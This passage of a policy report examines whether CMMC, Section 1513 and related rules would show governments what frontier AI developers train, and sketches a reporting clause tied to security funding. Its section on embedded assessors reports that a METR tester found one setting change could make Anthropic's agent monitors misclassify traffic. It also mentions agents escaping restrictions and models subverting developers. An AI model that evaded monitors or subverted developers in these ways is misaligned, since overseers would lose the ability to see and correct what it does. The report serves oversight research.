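| 3 | The same 110 plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years | Suspended before it began |

The first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, requires companies to assess themselves. Private assessors were due to take over much of the work at Level 2 on 10 November 2026, and the Pentagon's own assessors would have followed a year later. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). A memo of 3 September made the pause binding on contracting officers, according to Washington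 Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). Officers must remove the outside assessments from existing contracts and new tenders, MeriTalk reports. Companies must still protect the information, report breaches within 72 hours and assess themselves (Taft, *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*).

The main complaint was the cost to small firms. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That sum would be trivial for a frontier developer, so a funding programme could restore outside assessments for a handful of AI companies without reopening the argument about small suppliers. The Pentagon's task force on CMMC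 has outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), but the second phase had not restarted at the time of the hearing.

How much the government learns depends heavily on who does the assessment. A company that assesses itself at Level 2 starts with 110 points, subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, and enters the result in a Pentagon database. According to National Law Review, each covered system has a unique identifier, which officials can check before awarding a contract. Officials would see the score and a signed statement. A private assessor would see the systems but send the Pentagon mainly the results, and the company would keep the evidence for six years. Officials would enter the data centre only if the Pentagon did the assessment.

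Some officials still make such visits. During the pause, the Pentagon relies on government-led evaluations and self-assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The government-led evaluations use the same 110 requirements, so what officials could see at a developer's data centre would depend on whether they chose to visit and which systems the developer had put in scope.

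### Section 1513

Congress has ordered something closer to an inspection scheme for frontier models. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must extend existing schemes, including CMMC, to the extent feasible, and the Pentagon must write the requirements into its contract rules.

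Section 1513 has an unusually wide definition of what companies must protect. It covers AI systems that the Pentagon has acquired and the components involved in developing and deploying them. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), these include source code, model weights, training data, software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness, and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". A developer that sold the Pentagon a model would have to protect all of these, whereas the ordinary contract clause probably does not cover commercial weights at all.

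Congress's instructions to the Pentagon on an AI security framework are the best support for this view in any current statute. An inspector checking that a company protects its training data needs some sort of inventory of the data. To check that the company protects its methods, the inspector needs to know which documents and code repositories describe them and who can open them. Congress also told the Pentagon to concentrate on the most capable systems, and the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

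Other parts of the section suggest lighter rules. The requirements must, as far as practicable, be "narrowly tailored" to the particular technology and to what each company does with it, so a cloud provider that only stored a model should face different rules from the developer. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section does not mention inspections, but CMMC would require them if the Pentagon used it as the base and ended the suspension.

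The law sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that it required only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026, and that CMMC itself took years to get from legislation to contracts. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework, a draft contract rule or the progress report, though it may be working on them in private.

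Several recent US measures address AI security, but none appears to create an inspection duty for commercial training clusters. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes three: a security policy for AI used inside the Pentagon, a team to set standards for assessing models, and NSA guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum added instructions on testing and contract terms. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn these into requirements for suppliers.

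The bill that Senator Banks introduced with Senator Kirsten Gillibrand on 29 September would not require inspections either. It would apply to suppliers with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that has. They would report how they vet staff, control access, secure supply chains and prevent the theft of weights, and recertify their reports at least every 90 days. The Vanguard USA also describes a duty to report within 72 hours any "information, incident or development" that poses an acute national security risk. An official could perhaps read "development" to include a dangerous new capability, but the regular reports would be about security. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the measure as concerning commercial models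 already in use, so it might not cover a model still in training.

### An inspection of a training cluster

Suppose a developer has accepted public money to protect its weights and agreed to let Pentagon assessors inspect every system that holds them, using the 110 requirements at CMMC Level 2 plus the 24 at Level 3. The developer is training a model on 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and the assessors arrive 60 days into the run with a week to do their work. They usually examine documents, interview staff and test whether controls work.

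Inspections begin with the system security plan, in which a company describes its own defences. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists what the plan must cover: the systems in scope, their operating environment, the security requirements the company has put in place, and connections to other systems. The settlement gives companies good reason to write the plan carefully. The Justice Department alleged that two related aerospace companies had gone without plans for long periods and submitted inaccurate assessments. They agreed to pay $13 million, although the government alleged no particular breach.

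The figures below are invented, but each is the sort of fact that a plan, a diagram or a log would ordinarily contain.

| What assessors read | What it contains | What they could infer |
|---|---|---|
| System security plan | 12,500 training servers at one site, 200 petabytes of shared storage, another 1,500 servers running unreleased models for staff, and a backup with a cloud provider | The size and location of the cluster, the fact that staff already use unreleased models, and the existence of a copy outside the company |
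| Network diagram | 4,000 of the training servers form a group that runs the model on practice tasks and sends the results to the other 8,500 | Roughly a third of the cluster is working on reinforcement |
| Access logs | A 4-terabyte checkpoint every six hours for 60 days; 620 accounts with permission to open it, 85 of them active in the past month; an automated test system that opens one checkpoint a week | When the run started, the approximate size of the model, who works on it, and how often the company tests it |

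An assessor with some technical knowledge could go further. At two bytes a weight, the 4-terabyte checkpoint again implies 2 trillion weights, although the true number could be several times smaller if the file also contains the bookkeeping that a paused run needs to resume. The start date gives an estimate of the computation so far. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, then 100,000 chips running for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) perform

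100,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million ≈ 5.2 × 10^26 operations.

California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an assessor could tell that this one used about five times that threshold. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, since the assessor would have to guess how efficiently the chips were working. Still, it would be a fairly good estimate of a figure that officials otherwise learn only if the company tells them.

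An assessor would learn much less from the documents about what the model can do. The logs show that the test system opened a checkpoint every week, but the scores are probably in another database, and nobody needs them to judge whether a login is secure. The network diagram shows that the model is doing practice tasks, but not whether they are in mathematics, programming or biology. An assessor might learn the subject from a folder name, or from an engineer who explains more than necessary.

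Assessors also see only part of what the documents contain. An assessor might compare 30 names from the personnel department with the list of active accounts to check whether the company closes the accounts of people who leave, and needs only a few samples to check whether it keeps adequate logs. An assessor following the procedure could finish the week without noticing the checkpoint's size, although nothing would prevent them from noticing it.

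### Scoring the inspections

The scores use the same 0 to 2 scale as before. The facility clearance has two columns because its scores depend on whether the cleared area includes the training cluster. The secure-room column assumes that the developer has built the data hall itself to the intelligence standard. The Level 3 column describes the inspection above, and the self-assessment column describes the phase of CMMC now in force.

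| Kind of information | Clearance, cluster inside | Clearance, cluster outside | Secure room | CMMC Level 3 | CMMC self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a training run is planned or under way | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Computing scale and location | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Data and methods | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Capabilities measured during training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use inside the company before release | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
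| Who can reach the weights, and where copies are | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

A clearance inspection of a classified cluster scores the same as Level 3 because DCSA also requires security plans for classified systems. Officials could also arrive unannounced and interview staff in private, which are advantages the scale does not measure. The British clearance would probably score like the American one. The last row could rise to 1 if the company had recorded a model's escape from a test environment as a security incident and an assessor read the record. Section 1513 has no column because scoring it would mean guessing what the Pentagon will write, but a framework that made companies list their training data could raise the third row to 2.

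The highest score here is more than double the 3 for a written breach report, and a run with no breach scores 0. So the view is right that, in ordinary times, inspections can reveal more than reports do. However, as far as anyone has announced, the high-scoring arrangements do not yet apply to any frontier developer's commercial training cluster, and the one CMMC phase in force scores 0.

### What lies inside the boundary

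Inspectors check the places and systems that hold protected information. A developer with a Pentagon contract might have 40 cleared employees in an office near Washington and a training cluster in Texas. DCSA would inspect the office, but officials would have no obvious reason to go to Texas if nothing there is classified. The phrase "all areas and receptacles" sounds as if it could cover the cluster, but the reviews are meant to verify that the contractor is protecting classified information, and the company has to apply the rules at its cleared locations.

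A company's board may also formally exclude a senior manager from classified information if the inspecting agency agrees and the manager could not adversely affect the company's classified work. A developer could set up a small subsidiary for government customers, get security clearances for the subsidiary's managers and exclude the people who run the parent company's research. Commercial firms routinely make such arrangements, and this one would leave DCSA's inspectors talking mainly to people who knew little about the next model.

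Pressure to reduce the cost of CMMC also favors narrower inspections. Witnesses at the November hearing complained that vague markings lead companies to secure entire packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. They asked for clearer markings and for shared online environments where suppliers could work on protected material without storing it themselves. One witness said the Pentagon's own task force had also concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of firms bearing the costs. These ideas make sense for a machine shop, but a frontier developer could use the same approach to confine the Pentagon's data to a small separate system, and inspectors would then have no reason to look at its research clusters.

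A funding condition could avoid this problem because it would not have to start from the government's information. If the money is meant to protect weights, the agreement can define the boundary as every system that stores, processes or can reach them. During training, that includes almost the entire cluster, the storage, the test machines and the accounts of the people running them. The example above scored high because it assumed such a condition. Developers would probably resist such a broad definition and might offer to protect only finished models, whose weights they can keep on a much smaller system.

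Section 1513 falls somewhere in between. Its list of components covers methods and training data, but only for a system the Pentagon has acquired, which excludes a model still in training. However, developers rarely build a model from scratch, and the next one may use the same code, much of the same data and the same cluster. An inspector checking how a company protects the methods behind its current model could therefore learn about the next one, although the company could reasonably say that the newer files were out of scope.

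Arnold's proposal would remove the boundary problem. If the government classified the most capable models and the methods behind them, all of the training work would be classified, and inspections would cover it automatically. Officials would also have to learn a good deal about the methods before any inspection, to decide which ones are secret and write instructions for marking documents about them. Companies must already check samples of their own classification decisions during self-inspections, and DCSA can read the resulting reports. In a classified AI laboratory, some of those samples would be about training techniques, so the third row of the table would probably reach 2. Arnold would restrict this treatment to high-risk models and leave the great majority of AI development unregulated.

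### What inspectors look for, and when

The 110 requirements fall into 14 groups, including access control (the largest, with 22 requirements), audit records, physical protection and incident response. None of them covers what a computer is used to calculate, or why. An assessor can therefore do the job properly without understanding machine learning, and assessor training concentrates on locks, networks and staff. A separate practical question is whether the government has enough inspectors who could make sense of a training cluster.

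This weakens the view less than it might seem to. Inspectors don't need specialist knowledge to record the things that inspections reveal well, such as the size of a cluster and who can access the weights. Someone else in government could interpret this information later, as in the calculation of training operations above, if the inspector were allowed to share it. But inspectors would not collect test scores incidentally, and officials would probably most like to know about capability.

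Timing is a more serious limitation. If assessors visit for one week every three years and choose the date without regard to the company's plans, the chance that they overlap with a particular 90-day training run is about 97 in 1,095, or 9 percent. With yearly visits it rises to about 27 percent. If a company trained models back to back, assessors would always find a run in progress, but on a three-year schedule they would see only one or two of the 12 runs it could complete in that time. The duty to report changes would not reveal the other runs, because it covers only owners, managers and safeguards.

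The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has criticised CMMC for this weakness, though with hackers in mind. SC Media reports that she wants it to be more dynamic and less focused on assessments at a single point in time. Section 1513 also calls for continuous monitoring and an evaluation of commercial products that provide it. How much officials would routinely see depends on where the data goes. If a company monitors its own systems and shows officials a summary, they learn that its defences are working. If the monitoring software sends access logs to the government, officials could see checkpoints appear every six hours and know within a day that a new run had started. No published rule requires developers to send the government these logs, and a developer that had to do so would give officials much more information than an inspection would.

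The Pentagon does not need inspections to ask about training. Its October 2026 guidance on buying "unbiased" language models lets buyers request information about how a supplier trained and evaluated a model, depending on the intended use and the risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance is meant to check models for political slant and covers models the Pentagon is buying, so it would tell officials little about unreleased ones. But it lets buyers use a contract to ask suppliers directly about training, a question an inspector would need a week of reading logs to answer in part.

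## The view that governments should ask for information on training runs in return for security funding

Officials could ask a developer about a training run and make the answer a condition of security help, instead of inferring the run from login records. Many researchers want governments to see more of how companies build frontier models, but hardly any propose offering security help in return, so most of the idea of such an exchange has to be pieced together from separate proposals.

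One argument for tying security funding to information on training runs is historical. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the US government was directly involved in earlier emerging technologies because it funded and developed them, whereas private companies develop frontier AI and hold the critical information about it. Public money for security would restore a little of that involvement. CSET does not itself propose this exchange. It recommends that agencies share intelligence and security expertise with developers and, separately, that companies disclose how they intend their models to behave and how they manage risks, under legislation if they will not do so voluntarily.

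Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of IFP's August 2026 report, come closest to linking security funding to information on training runs. They want Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI would place its own staff inside frontier companies to learn about their major research projects and their use of unreleased models. It would also sign contracts with the same companies to support safety research and security, for instance by subsidising computing power or paying for better monitoring of AI agents. CAISI could easily make access for its staff a condition of these contracts, though the authors do not suggest it. They oppose legal mandates to publish the science behind AI progress but support laws on risk management and incidents. One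 bill they describe, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require a report when a model in purely internal use has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research, even if no intruder was involved.

Three papers set out the duties in more detail. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University would impose them by regulation and use access to chips as the reward. Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, would impose them by law. Jacob Charnock and colleagues would rely on companies agreeing to them. None of the three papers proposes security funding in exchange.

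### Notice before a training run

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in 2025) proposes extra scrutiny for training runs above about 10^26 operations. Officials would like to regulate models by what they can do, but they often learn this only after a company has finished training or even released the model, so Belfield uses computing power as a stand-in. Only a few companies can afford runs this large, and he expects each to do one or two a year.

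Companies above the threshold would have four duties, and he describes how each could grow stricter as models become more capable.

- They would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment first, and eventually wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch.
- They would report the physical and digital protection around the training process and the weights. Regulators could later turn this into fixed requirements based on RAND's five levels.
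- They would report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Auditors could then receive regular usage reports and perhaps inspect the sites.
- They would share the results of safety tests. Government institutes could later run their own tests, including during training, and decide whether a company may release the model.

When Belfield wrote the paper, a 2023 order by President Biden already required American companies to make such reports. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government would first have to reintroduce a reporting requirement.

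The usage reports could reveal little. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

Belfield's incentive is access to chips. A government could stop a company that refused oversight from buying enough of them for a frontier training run. Each generation of chips soon becomes obsolete, so developers have to keep buying more. A security grant gives officials much less influence over a company once it has installed the security measures. Belfield concedes that his scheme depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous concentrations of computing power. If developers learned to train them on scattered machines, or with far fewer operations, the threshold would miss them.

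He proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would set safety and security standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help other countries share the benefits of AI. Members of a linked agreement would export the most advanced chips only to states that met the standards. He thinks China would probably stay outside because of existing export controls on it and fears of espionage.

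Inspections come last in Belfield's plan. The IAEA took more than a decade to settle its model inspection agreement, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield would therefore limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors might only check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Even under the full plan, governments would learn that a training run was happening and roughly how big it was, but not the developer's methods.

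The paper's last proposal does combine government funding with government access to information on training runs. The United States and its allies would build the largest clusters jointly with the companies, under strict security, and train frontier models there. Belfield ranks this arrangement as more secure than private projects but less secure than a purely national one. The governments would need no reporting clause because they would be partners in the runs. This would also be by far the most expensive way for them to get the information. Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, which had an initial development cost of $400 billion.

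### Incidents defined in advance

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims.

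This definition is much wider than those in the breach rules. If an outside researcher showed that a novice could use the model to break into a realistic test network, the provider would have to report an incident even though nobody had attacked anyone. It would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, while the Pentagon clause allows 72 hours. The agency could then coordinate emergency steps to limit the harm.

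The agency's later powers are broader than any in the breach rules. To find the cause of an incident, it could query the model extensively, get some access to its internal workings, and read relevant documents and test results. It could then require every relevant provider, including those that had no incident, to improve their security and safety procedures.

Officials would still learn little about training under Ortega's regime. It covers models that a company has already released, although he notes that companies could in principle write the same cases for internal use. The agency also can't investigate until a claim weakens, so in years when no claim weakened, officials would learn something only if companies had to file their cases with the agency. A company that must report every weakened claim also has a reason to make few claims and word them vaguely, so the agency would need staff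 who could send vague cases back.

### Assessors inside the company

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that independent assessors work in a developer's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk staff. They concentrate on companies' internal use of AI agents. Assessors would examine whether the company notices when an agent misbehaves, whether an agent could escape its restrictions, and whether a model's behaviour worsens during training. To check for changes during training, assessors might test checkpoints from the middle of a run, because a finished model may no longer show a tendency that was visible earlier.

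The authors discuss seven design choices: what assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems. The authors recommend that assessors be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details from the report, but not findings that were merely unflattering. Assessors would take serious concerns to a senior manager and then to the board. They would turn to a government body only in exceptional cases, after the company's own governance had failed, and the authors doubt that companies will agree even to that while the arrangement is voluntary.

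A trial in March 2026 suggests how much insiders can find. One employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. The tester found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the monitors would probably miss it. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a fault that had left some agent activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

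The second trial followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. The transcripts were also missing about 10 percent of the original activity. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers later said that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A government with access to this kind of material would have the same difficulty reviewing it, probably with fewer specialists.

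Developers worry that assessors will overhear things outside their remit. Charnock and colleagues accept that this will happen and suggest company laptops, logs of what assessors open, limits on taking notes away, and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

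In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised them employee-like access. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

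Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies were seeking considerable control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement in its announcement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fails here because a resident bank examiner works for the government and METR does not. Anthropic also said that some information about its computing and training is too commercially sensitive to publish, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. Officials who read METR's reports would get those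 conclusions but not the sensitive information.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's part is the most informative about training. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims, including that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers and that monitors would detect reasoning about such subversion. OpenAI will give the team selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes it made during training.

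The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can talk to, and it can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones concluded that an investigation the company controlled so much was not truly independent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but judged that the agreements broke the September pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

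Neither company received security funding for these agreements, and under the terms as reported, the assessors' working material does not go to a government. The agreements are evidence that developers will show outsiders a good deal about training when they can choose the outsiders and settle the redactions in advance, but they are weaker evidence of what the same companies would show an official.

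### Protection and verification

Charnock and colleagues also list possible later tasks for embedded assessors, including testing the defences around model weights and checking whether a company is keeping a promise to limit its training runs. The same assessors could do both, but they would need different evidence for each, as nuclear inspections show.

Security inspectors at a nuclear plant check whether thieves or saboteurs could reach the dangerous material. They look at fences, guards, staff vetting and the rules for escorting visitors, and in the United States they also stage mock attacks. They assume the operator wants to keep the material safe but may be doing it badly.

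IAEA safeguards inspectors cannot make that assumption, because the state that owns the material may be the one diverting it. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count items, take samples, examine the records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anything was moved between visits. Some of their visits are unannounced, but their access is limited: they normally go to agreed points within declared facilities, state officials may accompany them, and the state must accept each inspector by name, partly to protect its industrial secrets. The inspectors are checking for diversion rather than how well a plant is guarded, so a well-guarded plant could fail if its owner was secretly making weapons material.

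Assessors checking the security of the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could give full marks to a company that was training a model nobody in government knew about. To catch that, they would need a declaration to compare with the machines. Over 60 days the cluster has 144 million chip-hours available. If the company declared 110 million for its main run and 20 million for other work, 14 million would be unexplained. At 10^15 operations a second, those hours amount to about

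14 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations,

or half the 10^26 threshold. Broken machines and idle time could easily account for a gap of that size. Hiding a whole run at the threshold would take about 28 million chip-hours, or 19 percent of the total, which would be harder to explain away. So a verifier with reliable usage records could probably catch a large secret run and miss a small one.

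This kind of verification needs a declaration, which no security rule discussed so far requires. It would also show officials only the first two of the seven kinds of information, because they can't learn about data or test scores from chip-hours. The tools are also primitive. Fist and colleagues discuss spot checks on computations and power meters that reveal what type of work a data centre is doing, but they estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology.

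### A clause that would produce routine visibility

For a funding condition to give a government routine visibility, something other than a breach has to trigger the duty to report. The condition also has to list what a report must contain, let officials see the records behind it, and name a recipient who can understand it. The breach rules fail on the trigger, and the inspection rules fail on the contents and the recipient. A condition that met all four needs could be quite short:

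1. At least 30 days before starting any training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations, counting further training of the same model, the company will tell CAISI the start date, expected length, sites and number of chips.
2. Every month during such a run, and every quarter otherwise, the company will report the operations used so far; the split between pre-training and later stages; the results of agreed tests in hacking, biology and AI research; which teams use unreleased models, and for what; where it keeps copies of the weights and how many people can reach them; and any unauthorised action by a model that it has investigated.
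3. On five working days' notice, CAISI specialists may examine the records behind a report on the company's premises and question the staff who prepared it. They may not copy weights, code or training data.
4. The agency that pays for the protection will receive only confirmation that the company has reported.
5. If the company misses a report and does not correct this within 30 days, the government may suspend its help, apart from urgent warnings about attacks.

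The monthly reports matter because a 90-day training run could begin and end between two quarterly reports. State and EU disclosure laws already require some developers to provide parts of the second item, which might make that item easier to accept.

The table scores the clause and the three proposals on the same scale as before. The Belfield column covers only his first set of duties. The Ortega column assumes that an incident has led to an investigation. Embedded assessors have two columns, one for what METR could learn under Anthropic's terms and one for what officials would learn from the published reports. All the scores are judgements.

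| Kind of information | Belfield | Ortega, after an incident | Embedded assessors | Officials reading their reports | Sketched clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a training run is planned or under way | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Computing scale and location | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Data and methods | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capabilities measured during training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Use inside the company before release | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
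| Who can reach the weights, and where copies are | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 14 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 12 |

The clause scores 12 because its second item follows the yardstick almost line by line, so the score is mainly evidence that someone could draft such a condition. The clause misses one point on data and methods, where the company would have most to lose, and another on harmful behaviour, because it covers only what the company has noticed and investigated.

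Removing any of the four essentials would greatly weaken the reporting requirement. If a breach were the trigger for reporting, the score in an ordinary year would fall to 0. If the rules did not list what a report must contain, a company could comply by writing that one run was in progress. Without access to records, officials would have to take the figures on trust and could not make the chip-hour comparison above. If the reports went to a contracting officer, a report of a sudden jump in a model's hacking scores might go unread. CAISI is the natural recipient, but Fist and colleagues think it needs 184 staff even for its existing responsibilities, and call the $84 million budget a minimum.

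### Whether a developer would accept the bargain

RAND's upper estimate for an enterprise-scale secure site was $345 million. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the 100,000-chip cluster costs $4.8 million a day to run, so the secure site costs about as much as 72 days of chip time. A developer that can afford the training run can probably afford the site, and might well pay for it to avoid sending monthly test scores to the Commerce Department. Cash is therefore a weak incentive until the sums reach the tens of billions that IFP expects for full-scale secure data centres. Besides faster permits, officials could offer classified intelligence about attackers or test attacks by NSA teams, which companies cannot buy.

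The government also has trouble refusing to help. Suppose a $300 million package would cut the chance of a theft by 5 percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer $4 billion and the rest of the country $40 billion. The package is then worth $200 million to the developer and $2 billion to everyone else. If the developer rejects the reporting clause, officials can withhold the package and leave the country exposed, or fund the package without the clause, which would leave the rest of the country $1.7 billion better off. A developer that expects them to drop the clause has no reason to accept it, even if reporting would be only a small burden. Nevo argues for public spending on the grounds that a theft would harm the public more than the developer, and this difference also makes a threat to withhold the money hard to believe.

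Congress could make the threat more credible by writing the clause into the law that provides the funds, so that officials could not waive it. Officials might also hold firm with one developer to preserve their terms with the others. It would be simpler to give the basic protection unconditionally and attach the reporting duty to a benefit that officials can withhold without endangering anyone, such as subsidised computing or a fast permit. Belfield's chips have this advantage, because denying them to a company that hides its training runs reduces the risk that worries officials, although it could also slow an American developer relative to its Chinese rivals.

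Voluntary terms have another weakness, which Charnock and colleagues identify in their own proposal. Developers that take part risk embarrassment and legal trouble that those staying out avoid. A funding clause would have the same effect, and the developer officials most wanted to know about might be the first to turn it down.

Still, disclosure may burden developers less than they claim, given what Anthropic and OpenAI have shown evaluators without payment. A developer might accept the first item of the sketched clause on its own, since a start date, a site and a chip count give away few trade secrets. That item alone would score only 4 out of 14, less than a good inspection of the cluster, but officials would know about a run a month before it began.

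## The view that security help and oversight of model development should be kept apart

The clause sketched above would use one agreement both to protect a developer and to show officials what it trains. Many companies would like the protection without the oversight. Some supporters of oversight also object, because they want a law that binds every developer, including those that never take public money. Neither side seems to have written specifically about security funding for frontier developers, so parts of both cases below are inferences from related rules.

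### What companies would fear

One fear is that companies would face too much paperwork. Fein and colleagues report that at the June meetings on CIRCIA, participants from several sectors asked CISA to align its rule with health privacy law and with the disclosure rules for listed companies. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to loosening the test for accepting a report that a company had already made elsewhere. Frontier developers also face new state laws, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as an emerging patchwork. A funding condition with monthly reports would add to these requirements.

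The cost is small for companies of this size. If ten employees at $400,000 a year each did nothing but write reports to governments, they would cost $4 million a year, less than one day's chip time on the 100,000-chip cluster. Duplicate reporting is a better reason to share forms between agencies than to drop the reports.

The concern about trade secrets is more serious. The sketched clause would give one agency the test scores, chip counts and locations of stored model weights for every developer that took the money. Those records would be an even better target for hackers than the database of CIRCIA reports that worried companies at the June meetings. Officials could reduce the danger by reading the storage records on company premises and keeping no copies, but this would make it harder to compare companies or notice changes over time.

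The third fear is that security officials would double as regulators. A company that suspects an intruder often has only fragments of evidence, such as an odd login or a transfer it cannot explain. Sharing these with the NSA early would help the company, and also the NSA if it had seen the same pattern elsewhere. But if the same officials could delay the company's next model, or pass the information to someone who could, its lawyers might tell the security team to share nothing until the law required it. If a developer that had been sharing 40 suspicious events a year began sharing only the four that met the legal test for a report, officials would lose 90 percent of the warnings. Other companies might turn down the help to keep officials out.

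American aviation offers a precedent for separation. Pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns.

Nobody appears to have documented a frontier developer refusing security help, or reporting less, for fear of oversight. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what the overseers could do with the information. A company has much less reason to hide a suspicious login from an agency that only collects start dates and chip counts than from one that can stop a release. Developers are also less hostile to oversight than the argument implies, since two of the largest have asked for more of it.

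### The case for a law that binds everyone

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation on 2 June 2026, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI proposed that CAISI test the most capable models before release, that independent auditors check developers every year, and that one federal law replace the state ones. Under this plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. Neither company gave public funding as the reason for these duties.

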